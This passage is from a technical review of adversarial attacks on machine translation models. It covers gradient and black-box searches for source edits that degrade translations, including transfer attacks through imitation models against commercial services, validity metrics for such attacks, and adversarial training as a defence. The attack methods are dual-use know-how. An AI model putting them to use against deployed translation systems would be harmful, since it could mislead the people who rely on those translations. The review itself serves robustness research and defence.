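The last column is the product of the other two. An attacker who needs only one working example can try several sentences, but an attack on one particular sentence will usually fail.

Some failures probably come from tokenisation. The imitation model has its own vocabulary, so even if an edit survives re-tokenisation there, the commercial system may split it into different tokens. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it can't inflate the results, because the attacker submits text to the commercial system and reads its actual translation.

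Imitating the target makes attacks more likely to transfer to it. When Wallace and colleagues instead ran the search on a model trained on public translations, 8.8% of the successful attacks also worked on Google, about half the rate they got with the imitation. The search takes as much computation as any other gradient search, and the attacker must first collect millions of translations and train a large model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data would cost between $10 and about $13,000, excluding training.

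To make copying less useful, Wallace and colleagues proposed that the provider sometimes return a slightly different translation, chosen to push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. In a test on their own models, this cut the share of attacks on the imitation that also worked on the original from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how far the translations could differ. At one setting, the defence lowered the imitation's BLEU score by 1.8 points and the provider's own by 0.8. It also requires generating 100 alternative translations per request, which is a lot of extra computation for a busy service.

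### Searching against a difficulty estimator

Kalikman and colleagues leave translation out of the search altogether. The difficulty predictor that supplies the gradients for their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization, is a network called Sentinel, which learned from human ratings of translations. The search minimises

$$D(t) + 20\,L_{\text{grammar}}(t) + 50\,L_{\text{cohesion}}(t)$$

where $D$ is Sentinel's predicted quality for the text $t$. The grammar term is the loss of a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English sentences, and the cohesion term keeps the texts in the beam from drifting apart. Sentinel and the grammar classifier share a tokeniser, so one table of gradients covers both.

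The beam holds 50 texts. At each step the program samples 64 single-token edits of each text and scores all of the candidates, about 3,200, exactly. One version swaps only whole words and then keeps the candidate with the lowest perplexity. The two-phase version, described earlier, also allows pieces of words in its first search. Its second search, which lowers perplexity, takes 40 steps and uses the tokens of Qwen 2.5-72B, a much larger language model.

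Kalikman and colleagues translated 200 texts into five languages with NLLB, TranslateGemma and Gemini-3-Flash. They scored the translations with xCOMET, another metric that estimates quality between 0 and 1 and needs no reference translation.

| Source texts | Average xCOMET |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 |
| Two words replaced by a prompted language model | 0.86 |
| Whole-word search | 0.86 |
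| Two-phase search | 0.82 |

The two-phase texts lowered the score by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. The search never used any of these models, which is an advantage over attacks that need the target's gradients, since Gemini's parameters aren't public. The search also needs no reference translations.

It is much less clear that Sentinel's gradients are responsible. When Kalikman and colleagues also tried replacing two words per text at random with common words, the average xCOMET for the same models and languages was about 0.75, well below anything the search achieved. Random swaps presumably produce worse English, and human raters didn't see them, but the two-phase search also produces nonsense before repairing it. A fairer test would run the repair phase on randomly damaged text and check whether the result was any easier to translate than the search's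 output.

Another reason for doubt comes from Zogaj and colleagues, who trained one version of their generator to lower the score of a Sentinel model instead of CometKiwi's. The Sentinel score fell, but the CometKiwi score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The generator had learned to join everything into very long sentences, which Sentinel rated as difficult but the translation models handled well. The token-by-token search can't lengthen a text in this way, which may be why it avoided the same failure.

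Human ratings of NLLB's translations fell modestly, from 3.8 out of 5 for the original texts to 3.5 for the whole-word search and 3.4 for the two-phase search, each with a margin of about 0.3. Ratings of the English texts' plausibility as real online text fell more, from 4.4 to 3.0 and 2.8 respectively. The search does not try to preserve meaning, and it changed one text from "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

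Some of the failures are still informative. The search changed a customer-service message to "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated "my cable" into Czech as "my telegram". In another text, "will not mince to people" became "not helpful" in German, which is a sensible guess at the intended meaning but not a translation of the actual words.

Producing two sets of 350 texts took about 204 GPU-hours on RTX Pro 6000s. The search for difficulty took only 10 of those GPU-hours, or about 50 seconds per text. The second phase took 191 GPU-hours (95.5 hours on two GPUs) for 350 texts, or 33 GPU-minutes each. It is slow because every candidate must go through a 72-billion-parameter model. Over 40 steps, the program scores up to 128,000 candidates per text but computes only about 2,000 gradients. If each gradient counts as three forward passes, gradients make up less than 5% of the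 computation.

### Predicting the gradient

The last way to avoid the backward pass is to predict its result. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient at the input from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. They tested it on attacks against three language models.

In their main result, the number of successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, so the increase comes from trying many more inputs per second. This suits an attacker who has many sentences and wants as many adversarial examples as possible, but not one who has a single sentence to attack.

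Skipping the backward pass can explain only part of the gain. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, removing it makes an attack at most three times as fast, but Ciosek and colleagues processed about 12 times as many inputs per second. The forward pass can also stop early, at the layer whose state goes into the formula.

Fitting the formula requires real gradients, and in one experiment it took between 159 and 260 seconds. Ciosek and colleagues use the same calculation as above and find that the formula breaks even after 1,280 to 2,113 inputs, far fewer than the learned attackers need. The formula works only for the model, goal and kind of text it was fitted to, so it may need refitting when the model is updated.

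Those figures are for attacks that shift embeddings without mapping them back to real tokens. Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients to shortlist token swaps, then checked the swaps with forward passes. Successful attacks per second rose by a factor of 2 to 2.4 wherever the attack worked at all, and success rates were about the same as with exact gradients.

A translation attack that checks many candidates would gain less. In the earlier example, which checks 50 tokens at each position, removing the backward pass would save only about 0.2% of the computation. The gain could be larger for one-shot and greedy searches that rely on the estimates, but a badly predicted gradient would also harm those searches most.

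Translation also poses a difficulty for a formula based on the encoder's internal state. The gradient of the translation loss depends on the target translation as well as the source, and the encoder's state contains no information about which reference a human translator wrote. The formula might do better when the attacker uses the model's own output as the target, because the source sentence determines that output.

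## Whether the attacks expose real faults, and how large the damage is

An edit that changes a sentence's meaning should also change its translation, so a different translation is a mistake only if the edit preserved the meaning. Michel and colleagues therefore call an attack valid only if the source keeps its meaning and the translation loses it. Their example of an invalid attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly".

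### Scoring both sides of an edit

Michel and colleagues turn this criterion into two numbers. The source similarity $s_{\text{src}}$ compares the original and edited sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The target decrease measures how much of the translation's quality is gone. If $y$ is the reference, $y_M$ the model's translation of the original sentence and $\hat{y}_M$ its translation of the edited one, then

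$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right)$$

The division makes language pairs comparable. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both give 0.25. The attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$$

which means that the translation has lost more than the source has. To see why the threshold is 1, imagine a perfect model and a perfect measure of meaning. If an edit destroys 60% of the source's meaning and the model translates the result faithfully, the source similarity is 0.4 and the target decrease is 0.6. They add up to exactly 1, and only a mistake by the model can push the total higher.

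Real measures are cruder. The chrF score between "he's very adversarial" and "he's very friendly" is about 0.39. Suppose a model translates the first as "Il est très hostile", which matches the reference, and the second as "Il est très amical". Both translations are reasonable, so the edit should fail the test. It does, because the chrF score and the target decrease of 0.50 add up to 0.89.

But chrF counts shared character sequences, so the test can also accept an invalid attack. Changing "he's very friendly" to "he's very unfriendly" gives a source similarity of 0.77. If the translation changes from "Il est très amical" to "Il est très hostile", the target decrease is 0.48 and the sum is 1.25. The test accepts the edit even though it reversed the meaning and the model translated it correctly.

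### How well the scores match human judgement

Michel and colleagues asked human raters to score sentence pairs from an attack on their French-to-English LSTM. The 900 French pairs each contained an original sentence and an edited version. Unrestricted replacements, nearest-neighbour replacements and letter swaps each produced a third of the edited sentences, and equal numbers of sentences had one, two and three changed words. The 1,200 English pairs each contained a reference translation and the model's translation. The model had translated an edited sentence in 900 of these pairs and an original in the other 300.

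Two people rated each pair from 0 (completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed). If they disagreed, a third person decided. The table shows the correlation between these ratings and three automatic scores. Unlike BLEU, METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
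|---|---|---|---|
| French (source) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English (translation) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. Even the correlation of 0.586 is moderate, since it means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. For swapped letters alone the correlation was 0.383, compared with about 0.6 for each of the other two attacks.

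### Which edits pass the test

Michel and colleagues then ran the three attacks on twelve models, covering three source languages, two architectures, and word and subword vocabularies. Each attack changed three words per sentence. The table gives the range of average scores across the twelve models. The sums are calculated from the chrF results.

| Attack | Source similarity | Target decrease | Sum |
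|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement | 0.69–0.74 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.93–1.01 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.73–0.78 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Swapped letters | 0.83–0.88 | 0.17–0.25 | 1.03–1.10 |

Only letter swaps passed on every model. Unrestricted gradient edits damaged the translations most, but they damaged the source sentences even more, and their average exceeded 1 on only one of the twelve models. Restricting replacements to nearest neighbours preserved more of the source but also reduced the damage to the translations, so these edits never passed.

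In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted attack replaced the first word with "construisant" ("building"), and the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Both replacements remove the "why" from the question. The third attack swapped two letters to make "Puorquoi", which any French reader would understand.

The ranking depends partly on the measure, because swapping letters keeps all the letters of a word, which raises its chrF score. When Michel and colleagues scored the source sentences with METEOR, nearest neighbours scored higher than swapped letters for Czech and German, but not for French. However, METEOR probably counts a misspelt word as missing, which is too harsh when people can still understand it.

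The target decrease can also miss real damage. After letter swaps in "C'était en Juillet 1969", the model's output changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month had disappeared, but the measured decrease was zero because the broken output still shared enough letters with the reference, "This is from July, 1969".

These results are a particular problem for gradient attacks because the edits that pass are misspellings, where the gradient helps least. On a word-level model, the gradient can only select which word to misspell. Michel and colleagues don't compare their attack with random swaps, so their figures don't show how much of the damage was due to using the gradient. In the character-level attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, swaps chosen by gradient were on average no better than random ones.

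### A study that found little damage

TransFool halved the BLEU score of 69% of the sentences it attacked, but in the same year, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) concluded in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* that modern models are "only slightly vulnerable". They compared three main kinds of attack, mostly on an English-to-Russian Marian model.

The first attack ranks token replacements with the first-order estimate, as *HotFlip* does. The new token's embedding must be close to the old one's, the attacker can change each position only once, and a token that starts a word can't replace one that continues a word. The attacker also can't change punctuation, very common words, or the first and last tokens.

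The second attack tries to get around the fact that BLEU has no gradient. Burnyshev and colleagues add layers to the encoder and train them to predict the BLEU score of the translation. If $z$ is the encoder's output and $f(z)$ the predicted score on a scale to 1, each step of the attack computes

$$z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon\, \nabla_z \left(f(z) - 1\right)^2$$

This moves $z$ so that the predicted score falls further below 1, and the decoder then translates from the altered vectors. The predictor never receives the reference or the translation, so it can learn only which source sentences tend to be hard. A bigger problem is that the altered vectors needn't correspond to any text, so an attacker couldn't submit them to a translation service. A variant for mBART50 avoids this by using the predictor's gradient to replace input tokens.

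The third attack makes random typing errors. Burnyshev and colleagues measured how similar the edited source was to the original and how similar the new translation was to the old one, then subtracted the second similarity from the first. A positive difference means that the translation changed more than the source. The table gives the differences for each attack's best settings. The last two measures compare vectors from pretrained networks and are meant to respond more to meaning than to spelling.

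| Measure | Gradient | BLEU predictor | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

A chrF difference of 0.13 corresponds roughly to a sum of 1.13 in the test of Michel and colleagues, so all three attacks would pass it. Measured by letters and words, the damage is therefore no smaller than in 2019. Burnyshev and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion because they also use measures of meaning, which show that the translation changed about as much as the source.

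The TransFool figure comes from a different kind of count, which ignores how much the source has changed. A few changed words can halve the BLEU score of a short sentence. TransFool also keeps trying new candidates, whereas the constraints in the 2023 study rule out many edits from the start. The choice of model probably explains less, since both studies attacked small Marian models.

Averages like these can hide severe failures on particular sentences, and an attacker may need only one. The published examples are also hard to interpret. The gradient attack changed "gallon" to "ormoneon" in "Cars get many more miles to the gallon", and the Russian translation then ended with "hormone". But the translation was already wrong before the attack, since it meant that the cars drive many more miles up to a gallon. Random errors changed the sentence to "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", and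 the model copied most of this into its output. Random errors were the strongest of the three attacks on most of the measures, but the edit in this example is large.

### Newer systems and random noise

Most of the models studied in this debate are small and trained on one language pair. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares such models, taken from the OPUS project, with three larger systems. The first is the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, an encoder-decoder model for 202 languages. The second is Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained further for translation. The third is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

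They added random typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the source words and scored the translations with COMET, a network that compares a translation with the source and a reference. They then fitted a straight line to the decline. Its slope gives the approximate number of points a model would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for English to French:

| Model | Score without errors | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
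|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four models translate clean text almost equally well, but when the words contain errors, OPUS's translations get drastically worse while GPT-3.5's barely change in quality. The errors that the larger systems now handle much better include letter swaps, the only edits that consistently passed the validity test in 2019.

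Size and multilingual training can't be the whole explanation. Swaps harmed M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as they harmed OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size as M2M did almost as well as the larger NLLB. Stable tokens don't explain the difference either. Pressing a neighbouring key in every English word raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, and from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS. GPT-3.5 still translated well despite receiving very different tokens, which suggests that such a model loses less of the edited text's meaning to re-tokenisation than OPUS does.

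The models ranked in the same order on social media posts. Peters and Martins translated posts, mainly from Twitter, along with versions that people had cleaned up by hand. From English to German, the estimated quality was lower for the original posts than for the cleaned-up versions, by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

The operator of an older model can also run a spelling corrector on the text before translating it. When at least half the words contained errors, a large neural corrector recovered more than 40 COMET points for OPUS in some conditions, and it lowered scores on clean text by at most 0.11 points. It made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse. An attacker who knew about the corrector could look for misspellings that it fails to fix.

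More recent language models still lose quality when the errors are frequent. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated typos from each language's keyboard layout and tested 18 open models. They compared these typos with random letter errors and with real edits from Wikipedia's history on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The scores are for translation, averaged over four languages.

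| Share of words with errors | Keyboard typos | Random letter errors | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 31.4 | 30.2 | 28.1 |
| 70% | 29.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The kind of error hardly matters at an error rate of 10% but matters a great deal at 70%. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of their effect doesn't reflect a fault in the model. Zhao and colleagues also found that typos harmed Gemma models' translations from English less than their translations into English. Peters and Martins saw the same pattern with swapped letters for Tower but not for NLLB.

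### Why random noise doesn't settle the matter

All of these tests measure average behaviour, while an attacker looks for the worst case. A sentence with 100 letters has 2,500 possible single-letter replacements, counting only the 26 English letters. If one replacement in a thousand ruins the translation, a test that makes one random replacement per sentence will find a failure in 0.1% of sentences. An attacker who can try all 2,500 will succeed on about 92% of sentences ($1 - 0.999^{2500}$), if the failures are spread randomly.

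A test can also miss the most harmful edits because of the errors it includes. Zhao and colleagues don't add typos to numbers, so that the values in a maths problem stay the same. Their test would therefore never change 100°F to 102°F, the edit Wallace and colleagues used to make a translation system output 22°C.

Random results are probably a better guide to the worst case for letter swaps than for replacements, because each word allows few swaps and the harshest setting in Peters and Martins puts one in every word. An attacker can still search for a damaging combination of swaps across several words, but has far fewer options than with replacements.

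### Worst-case edits to current systems

Attacks on commercial services provide more direct evidence. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on the translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu without access to the models' parameters. The method sorts 50 texts, each paired with the service's translation, into three groups of similar content, and trains a small classifier to predict the group from the text. It then edits a sentence to shift the classifier's prediction towards the most distant group, and submits up to five edited versions to the service.

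The table gives the relative decrease in chrF, followed by the semantic similarity of the edited and original English sentences.

| Service | English to French | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.28 / 0.87 | 0.48 / 0.86 |
| Alibaba | 0.49 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| Baidu | 0.45 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues ran TransFool as a baseline. It lowered chrF by 0.21 on Google's French translations, with a similarity of 0.83 and about 18 queries per sentence.

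The sums in the table run from 1.15 to 1.48, well above the 1.03 to 1.10 that letter swaps achieved in 2019. But they mix two scales, a neural network's score for the meaning of the source and chrF's measure of character overlap for the translation. If an edit replaces a word with a near-synonym, the semantic score can stay high, and a correct translation of the new word then counts as damage. The sums are therefore probably too high, and they don't measure how many of the new translations are wrong. Still, they show that a few edits can considerably change the output of a large commercial service.

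The 2026 work on harder test sets avoids this problem by judging each translation against the edited text, so an edit may change the meaning as long as the new text has a correct translation. The two-phase search of Kalikman and colleagues lowered estimated quality for all three systems in their main test, including Gemini-3-Flash. The drop was 0.07 for German and between 0.12 and 0.14 for Czech, Russian and Icelandic.

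Some of the failures the attacks cause are plainly faults in the model. In one text, NLLB left out a sentence about a woman laughing as she filmed a fight, although it had translated the unedited version of that sentence correctly. Other failures are harder to attribute to the model. One edited text has "a lifetime manufacturer joist" covering the parts of a pump, and it is unclear how to translate that well into Czech.

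Zogaj and colleagues checked whether poor English could explain the poor translations of their rewritten texts. Among the original texts, those with better grammar tended to have better translations, with a correlation of 0.48. Among the rewrites, the correlation was only 0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 50 texts, so the rewrites that people found hardest to read were not consistently the worst translated. This supports the view that the rewrites expose real weaknesses, especially with slang and idioms, but NLLB is an older system and the edits are far from minimal.

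None of this work measures how much a gradient search could damage a current model's translations while preserving the source's meaning, and nobody seems to have published such a test. It could be run on an open model such as TranslateGemma. It would need human raters for both the edited source and the translation, and random edits of the same kind and number for comparison.

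## Adversarial training and the price of its gradients

Adversarial training adds edited sentences to the training data, paired with the original translations, so that the model learns to translate them correctly. In its standard form, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed edit to each source sentence:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(X,Y)} \max_{X'} L(X', Y; \theta)$$

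The inner maximum is an attack, and training has to repeat it for every batch of sentences because each update changes the model and the old edits may no longer harm it. Zou and colleagues' complaint about computation therefore applies most strongly to training. TransFool takes 26.45 seconds per sentence, which is acceptable for a test set. At that speed, attacking once each of the 235,000 French–English pairs that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for training would take about 72 days.

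### One gradient per sentence

Training on one sentence pair takes one round of a forward and a backward pass, which is about as much computation as three forward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues train on both the original and the edited sentence, and use a one-shot attack that edits every word from a single gradient. If the program computes that gradient separately, it needs three rounds instead of one. The table compares this amount of computation with that of stronger searches that also edit each word of a 20-word sentence once.

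| Attack used in training | Equivalent in forward passes | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| One-shot | 9 | 3 times |
| Greedy search | 66 | 22 times |
| Beam search, width five | up to 306 | up to 102 times |

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that adversarial training took about three times as long as regular training, which agrees with the one-shot figure. Michel and colleagues, who make the three best replacements from one gradient, report an overhead of less than two times. The count of passes is also consistent with this lower figure, because a developer who trains only on the edited sentences skips one of the three rounds, and the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights.

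### What the French model learned

Ebrahimi and colleagues gave each word one flip, insertion, deletion or swap, in proportions taken from collections of real misspellings. They compared the model trained on these edits with one trained on random edits of the same four kinds, and with a mixed model. Half of the mixed model's noisy examples came from the gradient attack and half from real misspellings and randomly scrambled words. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

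| Training | Clean text | Real misspellings | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-based edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Mixed | 37.81 | 30.27 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Gradient-based training raised the score under attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.39 points. The model also did as well on random edits as the model trained on them. The score under attack rose from 5.50 to 26.51 in German, with no loss on clean text, and from 5.93 to 19.42 in Czech, with a loss of 0.91 points on clean text.

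The gap between 13.60 and 31.94 exaggerates the advantage of gradient-based training over training on random edits, because the attack on models trained with random noise started from text that already contained such noise, while the attack on the gradient-trained model started from clean text. But the model trained on random edits scored 32.62 on the noisy text before the attack, so the gradient-based attack still found many edits that this training had not prepared it for.

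The gradient-trained model did poorly on scrambled words because it was trained with only one edit per word, while scrambling can move every letter. The mixed model scored 34.42 on scrambled words but lost about two points under the gradient attack.

### Edits that teach the wrong translation

An adversarial example is a bad training example if the edit changed the meaning. For example, training on the unrestricted attack that replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" would teach the model to translate "construisant" (building) as "why". Ebrahimi and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing a character edit only if it produces a word outside the vocabulary. Otherwise the German "nacht" (night) could become "nackt" (naked).

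Michel and colleagues measured the harm on word-level LSTMs. They trained with a weighted sum of the losses on the original and edited sentences:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(X, Y) + \alpha\,L(X', Y)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the model trains only on edited sentences. Unrestricted replacements lowered chrF on clean text by 2.3 to 3.2 points, depending on the source language, while letter swaps lowered it by less than half a point. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the drop from unrestricted replacements nearly disappeared, because the model also trained on the originals. With swaps, the Czech and French models did slightly better on clean text than before.

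They then attacked the models with letter swaps. The table shows the percentage by which the attack lowered chrF, so lower numbers mean a more robust model.

| Training | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.1 | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| Unrestricted replacements, $\alpha = 1$ | 26.0 | 26.2 | 25.7 |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 1$ | 16.5 | 17.2 | 15.7 |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 20.4 | 20.2 | 16.1 |

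Training on unrestricted replacements made the models slightly more vulnerable to character swaps. Training on swaps helped, but these models turn all misspellings into the unknown token, so they may only have learned to guess hidden words from context. Michel and colleagues did not run the natural comparison, which was training with words hidden at random.

### Attacking the decoder's input as well

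AdvGen, the method in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, aims to improve translations of ordinary text as well as robustness. In the source sentence, it uses the gradient to choose among ten words that a language model proposes. The short list keeps the sentence fluent and avoids comparing the whole vocabulary, which the paper describes as a "formidable computational cost". Zou and colleagues' similar complaint is about the gradient rather than the comparison of words. Michel and colleagues found that the comparison needed little enough computation to use in training.

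AdvGen then edits the decoder's input. Under teacher forcing, the decoder always receives the correct earlier words, so it isn't trained to recover from mistakes. If AdvGen has changed "witch" in the source sentence "The green witch arrived", it may also replace "bruja" in the decoder's input, because the cross-attention weights show that "bruja" depends on "witch". The required next output is still "verde". Candidate replacements come from a target-language model and from the translation model's own predictions, and AdvGen chooses among them using a second gradient, computed with the edited source.

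AdvGen raised BLEU on ordinary text by an average of 2.25 points in Chinese-to-English translation. It also raised a large Transformer's BLEU from 28.40 to 30.01 in English-to-German translation.

Most of the gain came from editing the decoder's input. On the Chinese validation set, the plain Transformer scored 44.59, and training the language models alongside it, with shared word embeddings, raised this to 45.08. Adding edits to the source sentence alone, much like the attacks in earlier sections, helped little, giving 45.23. Editing the decoder's input alone gave 46.26, and editing both gave 46.95.

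The robustness test randomly replaced words with similar ones. With 15% of the words replaced, the plain Transformer fell to 35.71 and the AdvGen model to 39.89, leaving AdvGen 4.2 points ahead. More than half of that lead already existed on clean text. The evaluation included no gradient attacks.

### From words to phrases

Replacing one word at a time can destroy a phrase's meaning. In an example from *PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a word-level method turns "hot dog" into "warm dog", while the paper's phrase-level method replaces the whole phrase with "sausage rolls".

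Wan and colleagues' method picks the positions with the largest gradients, which scored 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU points higher than picking them at random. BERT, a pretrained language model, generates candidate replacements for each word of the phrase. The method forms all the combinations and keeps those that appear in a phrase dictionary. It then averages the embeddings and the gradients over each phrase and chooses the replacement by cosine similarity, as AdvGen does for single words. Wan and colleagues also train in both translation directions and reuse each direction's examples for the other.

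| Test | Transformer | AdvGen | Phrase-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 41.09 | 42.60 | 43.46 |
| German to English | 34.20 | 35.25 | 35.65 |
| English to German | 28.40 | 30.01 | 30.49 |

Wan and colleagues credit phrase-level substitution with 1.28 of the 2.37 points gained in Chinese. However, the version without phrase-level substitution seems to have chosen words at random from BERT's suggestions, so it lacked the gradient as well as the phrases. The phrase-level method without two-way training beat AdvGen, which uses the gradient, by only 0.64 points, and part of that could come from BERT.

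They also timed the training on eight V100 graphics processors. AdvGen took around twice as long as an ordinary Transformer, partly because it has to train two language models. Its inventors had put the overhead of generating the examples at 20% at most. That figure seems unlikely to cover the whole method, which needs a second gradient for the decoder's input and another round of passes to train on the edited pair. The phrase-level method took slightly longer than AdvGen when it used two-way training, and less time when it didn't. It saves computation by generating new examples only after the model has converged on the previous ones.

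### The same time spent on random noise

A fair test of these methods has to account for what else a developer could do with the extra time they take. *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) compared several kinds of noise for English-to-German translation. The gradient method shifts the embeddings slightly and never maps them back to real words. With a large Transformer, one training run using this method cost about $1,800 on rented processors. Ordinary training was three times as fast, so it would have cost about $600.

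| Training | Speed | BLEU | BLEU with 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 26.88 | 17.80 |
| Shifted embeddings, by gradient | 0.33 | 27.34 | 18.08 |
| Random words | 1.00 | 27.57 | 18.93 |
| Similar words | 0.92 | 27.37 | 23.13 |
| Similar words, some words blanked | 0.92 | 27.57 | 23.58 |

The faster methods matched or beat the gradient method on both tests. Familiarity with the test noise doesn't explain the strong results for similar words, because the test inserted words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the model trained on that kind of noise did much worse. With only 160,000 training pairs, the gradient method did best for the same number of training steps (36.09 BLEU). When the faster methods ran for twice as many steps, which took about as long as the gradient method, the best of them reached 36.22.

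This is a strong argument against computing extra gradients to improve ordinary translation, although it applies less directly to AdvGen, whose replacements with real words scored 1.84 BLEU points higher than shifted embeddings on the Chinese validation set. It doesn't settle whether those gradients help protect a model from attacks, because Takase and Kiyono tested only random replacements and no attacker who searches for the worst one.

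### Does a weak attack protect against a strong one?

The headline result of Ebrahimi and colleagues can't show whether training made the model more robust, because they used the same one-shot attack in training and testing. Training might only have made the model's gradients a worse guide to harmful edits, in which case the attack would fail even though those edits still existed. Their results on random edits count against that explanation. Random edits are chosen without the gradient, and gradient-based training still raised the score on them from 6.85 to 32.72.

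The experiment by Michel and colleagues comes closer to an answer. They trained with one-shot edits but appear to have tested with a greedy search that computes a new gradient after each edit. At $\alpha = 1$, training on letter swaps reduced the damage from that stronger attack by about a third in all three languages. Training with an attack that takes less computation can therefore give partial protection against a stronger one, although both attacks here used the same kind of edit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training.

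Neither group tested its adversarially trained models against an attack that tries to push a chosen word into the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search for this kind of attack, but only against ordinarily trained models. Such an attack may rewrite most of a single word, as in "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and a model trained on one edit per word may have little defence against it.

### What developers do now

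Published accounts of recent translation systems describe larger models, better data and random noise. Peters and Martins (ACL 2025) note that none of the open large language models they tested uses any technique designed for robustness, and that specialised training takes longer with larger models. A threefold overhead that added $1,200 to a training run in 2021 would add much more for a model with billions of parameters.

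A larger model also outperformed a small one fine-tuned on specialised data in one of their tests. Fine-tuning a small OPUS model on noisy Reddit posts raised its English-to-French COMET score from 77.51 to 79.37. Tower, the 7-billion-parameter language model, scored 80.65 without that training.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a way of choosing training sentences that resembles adversarial training in looking for sentences with room for improvement, but it uses no gradients. The developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each of a million candidate sentences per language pair twice, once with greedy decoding and once with random sampling. They kept the sentences for which sampling improved the estimated quality most, and used them to produce up to 10,000 synthetic training examples.

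Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adds noise to its training data. The documentation for its *OpusTrainer* program lists random typos, changes of case, missing final punctuation, emojis and lines of random characters, but no gradient-based edits. The program generates the noise afresh for each pass through the data. Mozilla leaves the noise out when it trains the models that produce synthetic source text, because noisier data usually lowers quality. In conference slides, Mozilla (2025) also listed web addresses, numbers and units of measurement among the things its models must handle.

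These examples don't show what commercial providers do in private. GPT-3.5 was the most robust model in Peters and Martins' study, but they had no information about its training. Training on random noise is sensible for web pages full of ordinary typos, but it is doubtful that it also protects against a gradient search, at least for small models. In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a French model trained on real misspellings, keyboard errors and scrambled words. It scored above 30 BLEU on each kind of noise, but 7.08 when they used the gradient to choose further edits.
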